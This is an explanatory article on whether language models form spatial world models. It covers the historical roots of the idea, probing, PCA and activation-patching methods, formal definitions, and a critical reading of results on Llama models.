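# Spatial world models: how AI systems represent physical space and the arrangement of objects

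## What does it mean to say that an AI system represents space?

A spatial world model is an internal representation of where objects are and how they are positioned relative to one another. Researchers look for such representations mainly in language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. These networks answer many questions about left and right or above and below, but it is much less clear how they do so.

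In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) fed a small open model sentences like "The cup is above the table" and "The book is to the left of the cup." Neither sentence gives the book's position relative to the table, but a system with a stored layout can work it out. It can put the table at (0, 0), the cup one step up at (0, 1), and the book one step to the left of the cup at (−1, 1). These points show that the book is above and to the left of the table, and that the table is below and to the right of the book.

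A system can also produce the same answer from word patterns. "Above" and "left" are the only relation words in the prompt, so a system that merely repeats them answers correctly. A system that has learned from its training text that books usually lie on tables gets the answer half right. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a system represents the layout, and a reworded prompt is a better test. Replacing the second sentence with "The cup is to the right of the book" leaves the arrangement unchanged, so a system that uses the layout still answers "above and to the left", while one that repeats relation words switches to "above and to the right". A system could also store the two stated relations as separate facts and combine them only when a question requires it. It can then answer every question correctly without representing a single layout.

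People care about the difference because, if researchers could find and read a layout inside a system, they could check how the system represents its surroundings. This matters for robots and other machines that act in physical space. Some also hope that a system that represents space roughly as people do will behave more as people expect.

### Where the idea comes from

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Craik (1943) described reasoning as a process of three steps. A person translates outside events into symbols, works on the symbols, and translates the result back into a prediction about events. This lets an engineer test a bridge mentally before any train crosses it. Craik supposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it. One of his examples of a model was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that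 looks nothing like the sea. It predicts tides because it combines oscillations as the tide does, and Craik called this shared pattern "relation-structure". By the same reasoning, a neural network can represent a room without containing a picture of it, if some quantities inside the network relate to one another as the objects in the room do.

In 1948, the American psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" for an internal layout of an environment that supports routes the animal has never taken. OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes the experiment behind the idea. Rats learned to reach food by going straight ahead and then turning. When the experimenters blocked that route and opened other exits fanning out from the start, the rats chose arms that led fairly directly to the food. Tolman inferred that they had a cognitive map. The evidence is weaker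 than its fame suggests, and *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* points out that psychology textbooks leave out the follow-up studies and that some researchers have wanted to drop the assumption that mammals form such maps at all.

*The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map* (Kubie, 2014) recounts how John O'Keefe and John Dostrovsky discovered place cells in 1971. These are neurons in a rat's hippocampus whose activity depends on where the animal is. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel built on this discovery in a 1978 book, which proposed that the hippocampus holds a map of the animal's surroundings. Summarizing the book, O'Keefe and Nadel (1979) described a map as a set of place representations joined by rules for the distances and directions between them. An animal with a map can take any available route from one place to another, while an animal without one can still get around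 by simpler rules, such as heading for a light or turning right at a corner.

They also illustrated why a map needs a fixed framework. If you stand at a billiard table with a red ball to the left of a blue one, then walk round to the other side, the blue ball will be to the left of the red, though neither has moved. Left and right depend on the viewer here, unlike the balls' positions on the table. Some psychologists doubt that animals or people have such a map. Their main alternative, according to OECS, is a cognitive graph, which holds local distances and angles but has no common framework from which to infer the others.

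*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) did much to popularize the phrase "world model" in machine learning, drawing together a line of work going back to 1990. A world model in this sense is an internal representation of an environment that a system can use to make predictions or choose actions. The paper describes a system with three parts that learned to play a car-racing game. The first part compressed each video frame into 32 numbers. The second predicted the next 32 numbers from the current ones and the action taken. The third, a controller with only 867 adjustable parameters, chose how to steer, accelerate and brake. When the controller received only the compressed frames, the car wobbled and averaged 632 points. When it also received the internal state of the predicting part, the average rose to 906, slightly above the 900 required to solve the game.

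Ha and Schmidhuber designed one part of their system to be a world model, so they knew where to find it. A standard language model has no part designed for that purpose. If it has a world model at all, that world model formed as a side effect of training on text, and researchers have to find it among the numbers inside the network.

### Hidden states and directions

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token an initial vector, a list of numbers, and updates these vectors through a sequence of layers. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention retrieves information from earlier tokens (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026, *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*). The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, and it has a few thousand entries in a model with a few billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).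 By the last word of the example, the hidden state can contain information about the cup, the table, the book and both relations.

One can think of a hidden state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, none of which is a height or a width in the room with the cup and the table. A direction is a vector in this space along which some property is thought to vary. If hidden states shift a certain way whenever the object is higher up, that shift is a candidate for an "above" direction.

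Researchers compare directions by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, if left is (−1, 0), right is (1, 0) and above is (0, 1), then left and right have a cosine of −1, and left and above have a cosine of 0. The sum of above and left, (−1, 1), has a cosine of about 0.71 with each of its parts. Real hidden states also share a great deal of content unrelated to the spatial relation, and this affects their cosines. If left and right both have a third coordinate of 5, their cosine rises from −1 to 0.92, although the difference between the two vectors is unchanged. A reported cosine is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers first subtracted what the vectors have in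 common.

### Reading positions out of a network

The commonest tool is the probe, a small model that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum. For the height of an object it would be

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

where *h* is the hidden state, and *w* and *b* are numbers that the researchers fit on sentences whose correct layout they know. They then test the probe on sentences that they kept aside. The test is essential, because a weighted sum of three thousand numbers can usually fit a few hundred examples perfectly even when the labels are random. Probes stay small for a related reason. A larger one may learn the task by itself, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns, and a high score then reflects the probe more than the network.

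For quantities such as coordinates the usual score is R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

Suppose three objects have heights 0, 1 and 2. Always guessing the mean, 1, gives squared errors that add up to 2. A probe that predicts 0.2, 1 and 1.6 has squared errors that add up to 0.2, so its R² is 1 − 0.2/2 = 0.9. A probe that predicts 4, 5 and 6 gets the order exactly right but has an R² of −23. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a less extreme case, in which probes still ranked cases roughly correctly on unfamiliar kinds of input while their R² fell below zero. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports peak R² values of 0.37 to 0.40 for linear probes on language models doing spatial tasks, which is clearly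 better than guessing the mean but leaves about 60 percent of the variation unexplained.

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It subtracts the average from a set of vectors, here a network's hidden states, and finds the direction along which they vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Researchers keep the first two or three directions and plot the result. If up–down and left–right appear as the main axes, then space accounts for much of the difference between the hidden states. But PCA ranks directions only by how much the vectors vary along them, and the top direction may track which noun is in the sentence. Plots of very few vectors can also make the structure look simpler than it is. Any three points lie in a plane, so a two-dimensional plot of three relations, with one vector for each, captures all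 the variation among them however the network represents space.

Representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience, compares distances between vectors rather than using directions. The researcher records one vector per object and makes a square table showing how much each pair of vectors differs. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes this table as symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal, where each item is compared with itself. The researcher then makes the same kind of table for something else, such as the objects' true layout, and correlates the two. *Representational geometry* explains that this avoids having to work out which neuron in one system corresponds to which unit in another. The software package *THINGSvision* applies the method to artificial networks and includes cosine distance among its measures.

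With the table, cup and book there are only three distances to compare. The figures for the two networks here are invented.

| Pair | True layout | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| table–cup | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| cup–book | 1 | 11 | 15 |
| table–book | 1.41 | 15 | 9 |

Network A's distances correlate with the layout at 0.98 and network B's at −0.87. B might group objects by something else, perhaps by how often they occur in the same texts. Real studies need many more objects, since three pairs can correlate by chance. The method also can't distinguish a layout from its mirror image, because both have the same distances. This matters for space in particular, since a network that put the book on the wrong side of the cup would score just as well.

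### Changing hidden states to see what happens

A probe, a PCA plot and a similarity table all leave the network as it was. A causal intervention changes hidden states and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Steering adds a chosen direction. Tehenan and colleagues write it as

$$h' = h + \alpha v_r$$

where *v* is the direction for a relation *r*, such as "right", and α sets the strength of the push. They then ask the model where the object is and count a success if the answer names the steered relation. There is an obvious worry about this. A vector that merely makes the word "right" more likely would pass the test without moving anything in a layout. It would be more convincing to push the book to the right of the cup and then ask where the cup is relative to the book, since the correct answer would now be "left".

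Activation patching overwrites activations, such as hidden states, in one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and then "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the hidden state at one layer and one position is replaced with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that hidden state carried enough information to change the city. In the cup and book example, the two prompts would differ only in "left" and "right".

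All of these methods need access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from models whose developers have published the weights. Tehenan and colleagues used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Qin and colleagues tested eleven open models with about 600 million to about 70 billion parameters. These findings may not hold for the largest commercial systems, which outside researchers cannot examine in this way.

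### Information that is there but unused

Interventions matter because a probe can recover information that the model does not use to produce its answer. A hidden state is a long list of numbers computed from all the text so far, and much about that text can be recovered from it whether or not later layers use that information.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether very small, two-layer networks use the information that a probe can read from them. They trained the networks on strings of nested brackets, where closing a bracket correctly requires matching it to the most recent one still open. A probe could read from the hidden states how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. Yet removing the directions that the probe had found did not reduce accuracy at all. When the researchers instead blocked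 attention from the closing bracket to its partner, accuracy on long-range matches fell by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point when they blocked a random link. Their further interventions suggested that the removed directions do feed into the attention step, so it may be too strong to call them unused. They leave open whether large models behave the same way.

Similarly, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one setting, a linear probe on a language model's final layer recovered the correct answer on 74 percent of the trials the model got wrong, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

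Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, patching the vectors for the objects flipped predictions even though probes recovered little about the count. In the last layer, probes recovered the count easily from these vectors, but patching them no longer affected the prediction. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a layout, and a successful one is weak evidence that the network relies on it.

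### Four things called "space"

Researchers use the word "space" for four kinds of content, and a result about one of them says little about the others.

Real places have fixed positions, which a model can only have learned in training. Researchers test for this knowledge by checking whether the model's hidden states for "Paris" or "Nairobi" predict latitude and longitude. Success may be less impressive than it sounds, because patterns in which words occur together already encode some geography, as Tehenan and colleagues note in their review of earlier work.

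The arrangement of objects described in text, such as the cup and the book, exists only in the prompt. The network has to work it out from the sentences rather than recall it from training, since the book could just as well have been on the right.

When objects appear in an image, their locations are in the input from the start. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, typically receive an image as a grid of small patches. The difficulty is keeping each location matched to the right object and connecting it to the right word.

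Positions in a game or maze are the most artificial of the four and the easiest to check. For instance, researchers train a network on sequences of Othello moves and then look for the board position in its hidden states, knowing the true board at every step. But a network trained on one game's moves is very different from one trained on a large part of the written internet.

A model may represent different spatial content in different tasks, even when all the tasks are given entirely in words. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* reports that the spatial features in language models overlapped little across relation, orientation and coordinate tasks.

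## How is a spatial world model defined?

Tehenan and colleagues describe a spatial world model as a structured representation in which relations fit together, complex relations come from simpler ones, and the structure as a whole matches human intuitions. Their formal definition is narrower than this description.

### The formal definition

Formally, a spatial world model is a triple:

$$\mathcal{W} = \langle \mathbb{R}^3, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{S} \rangle$$

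Here ℝ³ is three-dimensional Euclidean space, *O* is a set of objects, and *S* holds each object's position relative to an origin. In an example from Tehenan and colleagues, a cat is at the origin, a car at (3.2, 1, 0) and a bag at (1, 2, 0.5). The positions have to stay in the same order as the objects, or there would be no way to tell which position was the cat's. Any real system has to link each object's identity to its position, which is called binding.

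Subtracting one object's position from another's is the obvious way to work out their spatial relation, though the definition doesn't specify a method. The bag's position minus the car's is (−2.2, 1.0, 0.5). If the first axis runs to the right and the third runs upward, the bag is to the left of the car and slightly higher.

Two properties then tie the space to language. The first is a basis, a set of three vectors for "left", "above" and "in front" from which all the other relations follow. Opposites are negations, so the vector for "right" is minus the vector for "left". Independent relations are at right angles:

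$$\vec r_{\text{left}} \cdot \vec r_{\text{above}} = \vec r_{\text{left}} \cdot \vec r_{\text{in front}} = \vec r_{\text{above}} \cdot \vec r_{\text{in front}} = 0$$

The second property is composition. Every complex relation is a weighted sum of the basis vectors:

$$\vec r = \sum_i \alpha_i \vec r_i, \qquad \text{for example} \quad \vec r_{\text{above-left}} \approx \vec r_{\text{above}} + \vec r_{\text{left}}$$

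Composition is trivially true of ℝ³, because weighted sums of three perpendicular vectors reach every point in the space, but it could be false of a network. The paper's main model has hidden states with 3,072 entries, and nothing in its design forces the vector for "above and to the left" to lie near the sum of the vectors for "above" and "left". The network could have an unrelated vector for each combination, much as English has the separate word "mare" for a female horse.

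In the formal definition, human intuition affects only the choice of axes. A layout with diagonal axes, one running up and to the left and the other up and to the right, would contain the same information and support the same inferences, but its axes wouldn't correspond to common words.

### A worked layout

Two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Let "right" be (1, 0) and "above" be (0, 1), let every step be one unit long, and add a lamp to the table, cup and book:

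1. The cup is above the table.
2. The book is to the left of the cup.
3. The lamp is below the book.

The table, cup and book keep their earlier positions at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and the lamp goes at (−1, 0). No sentence relates the lamp to the table, but adding the three steps gives the answer:

$$(0, 1) + (-1, 0) + (0, -1) = (-1, 0)$$

The lamp is directly to the left of the table.

Now suppose the text continues, "The lamp is to the right of the table." Any three of the four sentences have a layout that fits them, but all four together have none. In any layout, the steps around a closed loop add up to zero, because the loop ends where it began. Going from the table to the cup, the book, the lamp and back to the table, the last step is now (−1, 0), since the fourth sentence puts the table to the left of the lamp. The total is

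$$(0, 1) + (-1, 0) + (0, -1) + (-1, 0) = (-2, 0)$$

If "above" and "below" mean directly above and directly below, the cup is vertically in line with the table and the lamp with the book, so the lamp has to be to the left of the table whatever the step lengths.

### Composition and coherence

Composition means that a system builds relations such as "above and left" out of "above" and "left". The system's representation of one scene is coherent if a single layout could make all of it true.

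A system can have composition without coherence. Suppose it has perfect vectors for all the basic relations and adds them correctly, but stores the four sentences above as four separate facts. It then represents the lamp as both left and right of the table, and its answer depends on which facts it uses.

A system can also give consistent answers about each scene without applying what it stores about one scene to another. Three objects can occupy different cells of a three-by-three grid in 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 ways. A system could assign each arrangement an arbitrary number and store a full set of answers beside it. Its answers about a scene would never conflict, because each entry describes a possible arrangement. But nothing stored about "above" in one entry would carry over to another, and adding a fourth object would require a new table with 3,024 entries.

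The formal definition includes composition as an explicit property. Coherence comes from the format, because a list of positions can't describe an impossible scene. A system that stored only positions would have to reject, ignore or reinterpret one of the four sentences. If the vectors for relations inside a network add up as they should, that supports composition, but the network may still have no single layout. Qin and colleagues, for example, found that language models mostly stored relations as pairwise links and combined them when a question required it. Such a system can compose relations, but its format doesn't ensure that they are coherent.

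### "Above" as a region

The contradiction in the worked example depends on reading "above" as "directly above". In ordinary English, a lamp can hang above a table without being over its exact center. Zwarts and Gärdenfors (2015), in *Locative and Directional Prepositions in Conceptual Spaces*, treat a spatial preposition as a region, which is a set of vectors that start at the reference object. The region for "above" is a cone around the upward direction. The cone's edge is vague and depends on context, but they put it at 45 degrees for concreteness.

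On this reading, the four sentences no longer contradict one another. They are all true if the table is at (0, 0), the cup at (2, 3), the book at (1, 3) and the lamp at (3, 0). The cup is about 34 degrees off straight up from the table, which counts as above, and the lamp is about 34 degrees off straight down from the book, which counts as below. The book is to the left of the cup, and the lamp is to the right of the table.

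If a cup is above a table and a book is to the left of the cup, adding the two direction vectors places the book above and to the left of the table. This is the typical arrangement, but the description is also true if the book is above and slightly to the right of the table, with the cup farther right. Other descriptions are contradictory even if "to the left of" requires only some leftward displacement. For example, A can't be to the left of B, B to the left of C and C to the left of A. The three steps would have to add up to zero to return to the starting point, which is impossible if each has a leftward part.

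Other spatial words don't fit a scheme with one direction per relation. In Zwarts and Gärdenfors's account, "near", "far", "inside" and "outside" depend on distance from the reference object, and "between" needs two reference objects. On the usual analysis, "beside" covers both sides, but the vectors for "left" and "right" add up to zero, so their sum can't represent it. The six relations that Tehenan and colleagues chose (left, right, above, below, in front and behind) are the ones that suit a definition based on directions.

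### What the definition omits

Tehenan and colleagues restrict their analysis to static arrangements and leave out rotation and distance. They also say they did not investigate movement, change over time or object permanence (the continued existence of an object that is out of view).

Leaving out distance is slightly odd, because positions in Euclidean space determine distances. The bag and the car in the example are about 2.5 units apart. But the relations in the study require much less than Euclidean space. A ranking of the objects along each axis is enough to tell which is further left or higher up. Evidence about "left" and "above" therefore can't establish that a network represents how far apart objects are.

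A layout of points also leaves out the size and shape of objects. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, asked GPT-4 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It answered correctly in all ten attempts, but when they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it answered wrongly in eight of ten. A person can answer both versions by imagining the objects. A layout of points would not help with either version, because it represents a ball on a box and a box on a ball as one point above another, with only the names swapped.

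Containment has the same problem. A coin in the middle of a box has the same position as the box, so their positions don't show which object contains the other.

The definition records only positions. To work out what is on an observer's left, a system also needs to know where the observer is and which way they are facing, so that it can rotate the layout to match their view. This gap could matter because *SpatialText* (2026) reports that language models reason well within a fixed overall frame but fail systematically when they have to take an observer's perspective.

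Representing movement requires a position for each moment or stage. Zwarts and Gärdenfors represent a path as a function that assigns a position to every number from 0 to 1. A path "into" a forest starts outside the forest at 0 and ends inside it at 1.

Magnan and Kozlowski (2026), in *The Missing Root*, view spatial structure more broadly, including coordinate frames, solid boundaries and how objects move. They added a separate workspace for the states of objects to a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. When the model generated an answer, they blocked its access to the earlier prose, so it had to use the workspace. Their tests were two-dimensional. Because they built the workspace into the model, the tests show what a model can do with one but not whether ordinary models develop one.

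A good definition doesn't have to require a model to represent everything in a space. Yildirim and Paul describe a theory of planning in which a person looking for a route through a maze represents only the walls that matter for the route. By that standard, a layout of points may be enough for answering questions about left and right, but it clearly isn't enough for packing a suitcase.

### Coordinates and relational formats

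A list of coordinates is one of several ways to represent an arrangement of objects. Albrecht (2022), in *Entity-based Models*, an introduction to how geographic software represents space, orders these by how much structure they impose. In a plain graph, the length of the link between two items has no meaning. A coordinate system adds a unit of measurement along each axis, but the axes may be skewed or have different units. Pythagoras' theorem gives distances only when the axes are perpendicular and have the same scale.

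| Format | What comes free | What a system must compute |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Coherence; any direction or distance by one subtraction | Contact and containment, which also need sizes and shapes |
| Graph of pairwise relations | The stated relations | Unstated relations, by chaining; coherence |
| RCC-8 | Contact, overlap and containment for the stated pairs | Unstated pairs, from a table of rules; coherence |
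| Scene graph | Stated relations and attributes, including non-spatial ones | Almost everything else, with different rules for different labels |

Coordinates are more compact than a list of relations, since a hundred objects in three dimensions need 300 numbers, while a complete graph of their relations needs 4,950 links. According to Albrecht, early geographic systems computed these relations in advance and stored them in tables, whereas current ones usually calculate them from coordinates when needed.

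But coordinates can also be too definite. For example, suppose a text says "The book is to the left of the cup" and "The pen is to the right of the book." If each step is one unit, the pen's position relative to the cup is −1 + 1 = 0, which puts it in the same place as the cup. The text doesn't support this, since the pen could be on either side of the cup. A graph can leave the relation open by having no link between the pen and the cup. A system that uses coordinates would need a range of possible positions or several alternative layouts to do the same.

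Qualitative spatial calculi handle such gaps explicitly. The best known is RCC-8, which grew out of work by Randell, Cohn and Cui (*Relational reasoning in the region connection calculus*). It describes regions instead of points, and any two regions stand in exactly one of eight relations. They can be disconnected, touch from outside, partly overlap or be equal. In the other four relations, one region lies inside the other. These differ in which region is inside and whether it touches the other's boundary.

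A composition table lists the possible relations between two objects, given how each relates to a third. If a ring is well inside a box and the box is disconnected from a shelf, then the ring is disconnected from the shelf. If a cup is disconnected from a box and the box is disconnected from a lamp, any of the eight relations could hold between the cup and the lamp. *An Evaluation of ChatGPT-4's Qualitative Spatial Reasoning Capabilities in RCC-8* (2023) reports that the model got the second combination wrong. Its answers across the whole table were much better than chance but far from correct.

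RCC-8 can represent containment, which a layout of points cannot, but it has no left or right. Its users also have to check that the relations are consistent with one another, which is fairly easy when every pair of regions has one definite relation. *Relation Variables in Qualitative Spatial Reasoning* cites a proof by Bennett that, in this case, the whole scene is possible if every group of three regions obeys the composition table. For a scene with 100 regions, that means checking 161,700 groups.

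The task gets harder when the description leaves alternatives open, such as "touching or overlapping". The standard algorithm checks every triple and removes the options it can rule out. As *Efficient Methods for Qualitative Spatial Reasoning* (2011) explains, a description can pass this check and still be impossible, although the check is enough for some restricted sets of relations. *The Complexity of Reasoning about Spatial Congruence* (2011) notes that for RCC-5, a coarser version that ignores boundaries, the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Keeping separately stored relations coherent would therefore be a real computational problem for a network, and occasional failures would be unsurprising.

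Scene graphs are a looser format that computer-vision researchers use to describe images. Objects are nodes, and the links between them have labels such as "on", "behind" or "holding". A system can read "the cup is on the table" directly from the graph. To infer that the cup is in the kitchen because the table is, it also needs a rule about "on" and "in", and no such rule applies to "holding".

### How this fits general definitions of a world model

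*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that there is no agreed definition of a world model in general. Yildirim and Paul require a homomorphic representation, one that preserves the relations among the parts of what it represents. If a book is to the left of a cup, the representation of the book must stand in a corresponding relation to the representation of the cup. This is close to what Craik called relation-structure. Yildirim and Paul also require the representation to be causal, meaning that it captures how processes in the world work, as a physics engine captures the way objects fall. To have what they call worldly knowledge, a system must use this representation when it answers.

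A static layout preserves structure but contains no processes. It would also not meet the standard in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, which requires compressed models that a person or system can run as simulations to make predictions. By these stricter standards, a spatial world model as Tehenan and colleagues define it is one part of a world model.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a world model, set a lower bar. For them it is enough to represent the current state of the world, with no ability to simulate actions. Their condition, with the notation slightly simplified, is

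$$\varphi(w) = g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big)$$

Let *w* be the real arrangement of the cup, table and book. The function α turns *w* into text, *f*₁ is the part of the network that turns the text into hidden states, and *g* computes positions from those hidden states. The function φ computes the positions directly from *w*. The positions from *g* and φ must match, at least approximately.

A complicated *g*, like a complicated probe, could itself compute the world state, so Li and colleagues require *g* to be simple. They also call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could extract it from the input.

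That condition is hard to meet with spatial sentences. In "The cup is above the table", the word "above" already gives the relation. Even in the two-sentence example, a weighted sum of word counts, with (0, 1) for "above" and (−1, 0) for "left", gives the book's position relative to the table. Counting words fails when the order of the nouns matters, because "The book is to the left of the cup" and "The cup is to the left of the book" contain the same words but describe opposite arrangements. A test that always introduces the objects in the same order therefore can't distinguish a learned layout from a weighted sum of word counts.

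Li and colleagues also define a "causal" world model, but unlike Yildirim and Paul, they mean that the represented state determines some aspect of the network's output. Researchers test for this with steering and activation patching. Li and colleagues also allow for "local" world models, which work only for some kinds of input, and speculate that these are the most researchers can hope for in general-purpose systems.

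These conditions all concern the inside of the network. Li and colleagues argue that perfect answers are not enough, since a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table without having a model of the game. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) relies more on behavior. It treats success on unfamiliar arrangements, and equal success on the same problem in different formats, as signs of a spatial world model. Such tests can still rule out a great deal, including the table of 504 arrangements, which would fail if a fourth object were added.

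### Does the representation have to be linear?

Tehenan and colleagues define the world models they look for as linear representations of space and objects. Linearity is useful in practice because it limits the complexity of the readout to that of a weighted sum. It also makes intervention simple, because if positions are weighted sums of the hidden state, adding a fixed vector to that state moves an object by a fixed amount.

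But a network could represent a layout accurately in another form. Suppose it stored each object's polar coordinates, which are its distance and angle from the table. Four objects one unit away, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, have horizontal positions of 1, 0, −1 and 0. The best weighted sum of distance and angle predicts these with an R² of only 0.4, and does no better for the vertical positions. The network would therefore score poorly on a linear probe even though it stores the layout exactly. Zwarts and Gärdenfors find it plausible that brains use both polar and ordinary coordinates, and they cite evidence of cells of both kinds in macaques.

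Requiring the axes to be at right angles is stricter still. If a network represented "left" as (−1, 0) and "above" as (0.5, 1), its axes would be skewed, but composition by vector addition would still work, and a linear probe could correct for the skew. Right angles make it easier to change an object's height without changing its other coordinates, and to measure distances.

It therefore seems better to treat linearity as a hypothesis about how networks encode space than as part of the definition of a spatial world model. Li and colleagues similarly allow the readout to be a linear function or something else, such as a small neural network. Tehenan and colleagues tested linearity by training non-linear probes alongside linear ones, reasoning that a large gap in performance would point to a non-linear representation.

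## Do language models place the objects in a sentence in a coordinate space?

Tehenan and colleagues tested their definition mainly on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 3 billion parameters. They combined 61 object nouns with six relations in sentences of the form "The cup is above the table", and joined some of these sentences into longer prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the hidden state at the last token before the period, which belongs to the second noun. They report results for layers 8, 16 and 24. They also ran smaller checks on Llama-3.2-1B and on Qwen3-1.7B, a model from Alibaba.

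The argument that the model has a coordinate space is based on four findings. A linear probe can identify which relation a sentence describes. Opposite relations have roughly opposite directions. The direction for a combined relation, such as "above and to the left", resembles the sum of the directions for "above" and "to the left". And adding a relation's direction to a hidden state changes the model's answers.

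### The relation word is in the prompt

The linear probe identified the relation with accuracy near 1.00, and a non-linear probe did no better. Tehenan and colleagues conclude that the model encodes spatial relations linearly.

However, the prompt contains the answer. Each relation has its own word, so a program that searched the sentence for "above", "behind" and the other relation words would also score 1.00 without representing space. By the second noun, attention could already have copied the relation word forward. The probe shows that the hidden state still contains information about which word it was. It would probably do just as well on "The cup is older than the table" and "The cup is cheaper than the table", which describe no spatial layout.

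This also makes comparing the two probes a weaker test of linearity, because both score at ceiling and either can easily recover a word's identity.

In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) probed CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and compared the results with a baseline that used only word counts. The probe had to identify one of 16 possible relations in captions of up to five sentences. It was right 24 percent of the time when given CLIP's vector for the whole caption, compared with 63 percent when given only the number of times each word occurred. When given the hidden states of the relation word itself, it was almost always right. CLIP's text encoder is a very different network from Llama, so the low score for whole captions can't be assumed to apply to Llama, but the study does show that a near-perfect score can come from the word alone.

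Garg and Shani also swapped the nouns in 1,280 captions, so that "cat on mat" became "mat on cat", and trained a probe to tell the original captions from the swapped ones. Both versions contain the same words, so a probe given only word counts has an accuracy of exactly 50 percent. A probe given CLIP's caption vectors reached 57 percent, and some of that small gain may reflect plausibility, since cups are on tables more often than tables are on cups.

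A similar test would work for Llama. "The cup is above the table" and "The table is below the cup" describe one arrangement, while "The table is above the cup" and "The cup is below the table" describe the reverse. Suppose a probe must predict whether the cup is higher. "Above" appears once in each pair, and the cup is named first once in each pair, so neither clue helps by itself. The probe can succeed only if the hidden state combines them. In the template that Tehenan and colleagues used, the first noun is always the object whose place the sentence gives, so the first object's relation to the second always matches the relation word.

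Scores are much lower when a model has to infer the relation. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* reports R² values just under 0.4 for linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The problems were in English, with several statements connecting the objects, and the question was about two objects that no single statement relates. These figures aren't directly comparable with an accuracy near 1.00, because the task is harder and the measure is different, but the contrast is what one would expect if much of the near-perfect score came from the word.

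Tehenan and colleagues also report a cluster purity of 77.5 percent. Clustering groups items by similarity without using their labels, and purity is the share of items that have the most common label in their group. The figure is hard to interpret on its own because purity tends to rise with the number of groups, reaching 100 percent when every item has its own group.

### What PCA does to opposite relations

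Tehenan and colleagues tested whether opposite relations are negations of each other by measuring how closely one direction in each pair matches the negative of the other. A score of 1 means the two directions are exactly opposite, and 0 means they are at right angles. The researchers measured this in the model's full 3,072-dimensional space, and again after using PCA to reduce the space to a few dimensions. Each cell below gives the score before PCA, then the score after.

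| Pair | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 0.824 → 0.999 | 0.966 → 0.999 | 0.964 → 0.997 |
| Above and below | 0.537 → 0.729 | 0.386 → 0.789 | 0.447 → 0.978 |
| In front and behind | 0.123 → 0.877 | 0.074 → 0.955 | 0.113 → 0.995 |

After PCA, layer 24 has an almost perfect set of axes. Before PCA, only "left" and "right" are close to opposite, while "in front" and "behind" are about 96 degrees apart, nearly a right angle. The paper suggests that the spatial structure improves in deeper layers, but this is clearest in the figures after PCA. Before PCA, "above" and "below" are less opposed at layer 24 than at layer 8, and the angle between "in front" and "behind" hardly changes.

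A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how PCA can turn 0.11 into 1. Take six vectors of length 1 that form three pairs. The two vectors in a pair, *a* and *a′*, have a cosine of −*c*, and vectors from different pairs are at right angles. Then

$$\|a - a'\|^2 = 2 + 2c, \qquad \|a + a'\|^2 = 2 - 2c$$

The variation of *a* and *a′*, measured by adding up their squared components, is 1 + *c* along their difference and 1 − *c* along their sum. PCA subtracts the average of all six vectors, which does not change the differences and cannot increase the variation along the sums. So whenever *c* is greater than zero, the first three principal components are the three differences.

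Keeping only those components removes everything that *a* and *a′* have in common. It leaves two vectors of length √((1 + *c*)/2) that point in opposite directions along the difference between *a* and *a′*, so their cosine is −1 whatever *c* was. With *c* = 0.11, the differences account for only slightly more variation than the shared parts (1.11 versus 0.89). The plot still shows the same perfect axes as it would with *c* = 0.9, although the discarded directions hold about 35 percent of the total variation.

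The result for layer 24 does suggest some real pairing, though it can't show how strong the pairing is. If vectors from different pairs have a cosine of *x* instead of 0, the differences come first in PCA only if −*c* is less than *x*, meaning that the vectors within a pair must be more opposed than vectors from different pairs. Six unrelated vectors would not usually meet this condition for all three pairs.

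The opposition between left and right doesn't depend on PCA. It is very strong in the full 3,072-dimensional space, at 0.964, whereas two random directions there almost always have a cosine within 0.06 of zero.

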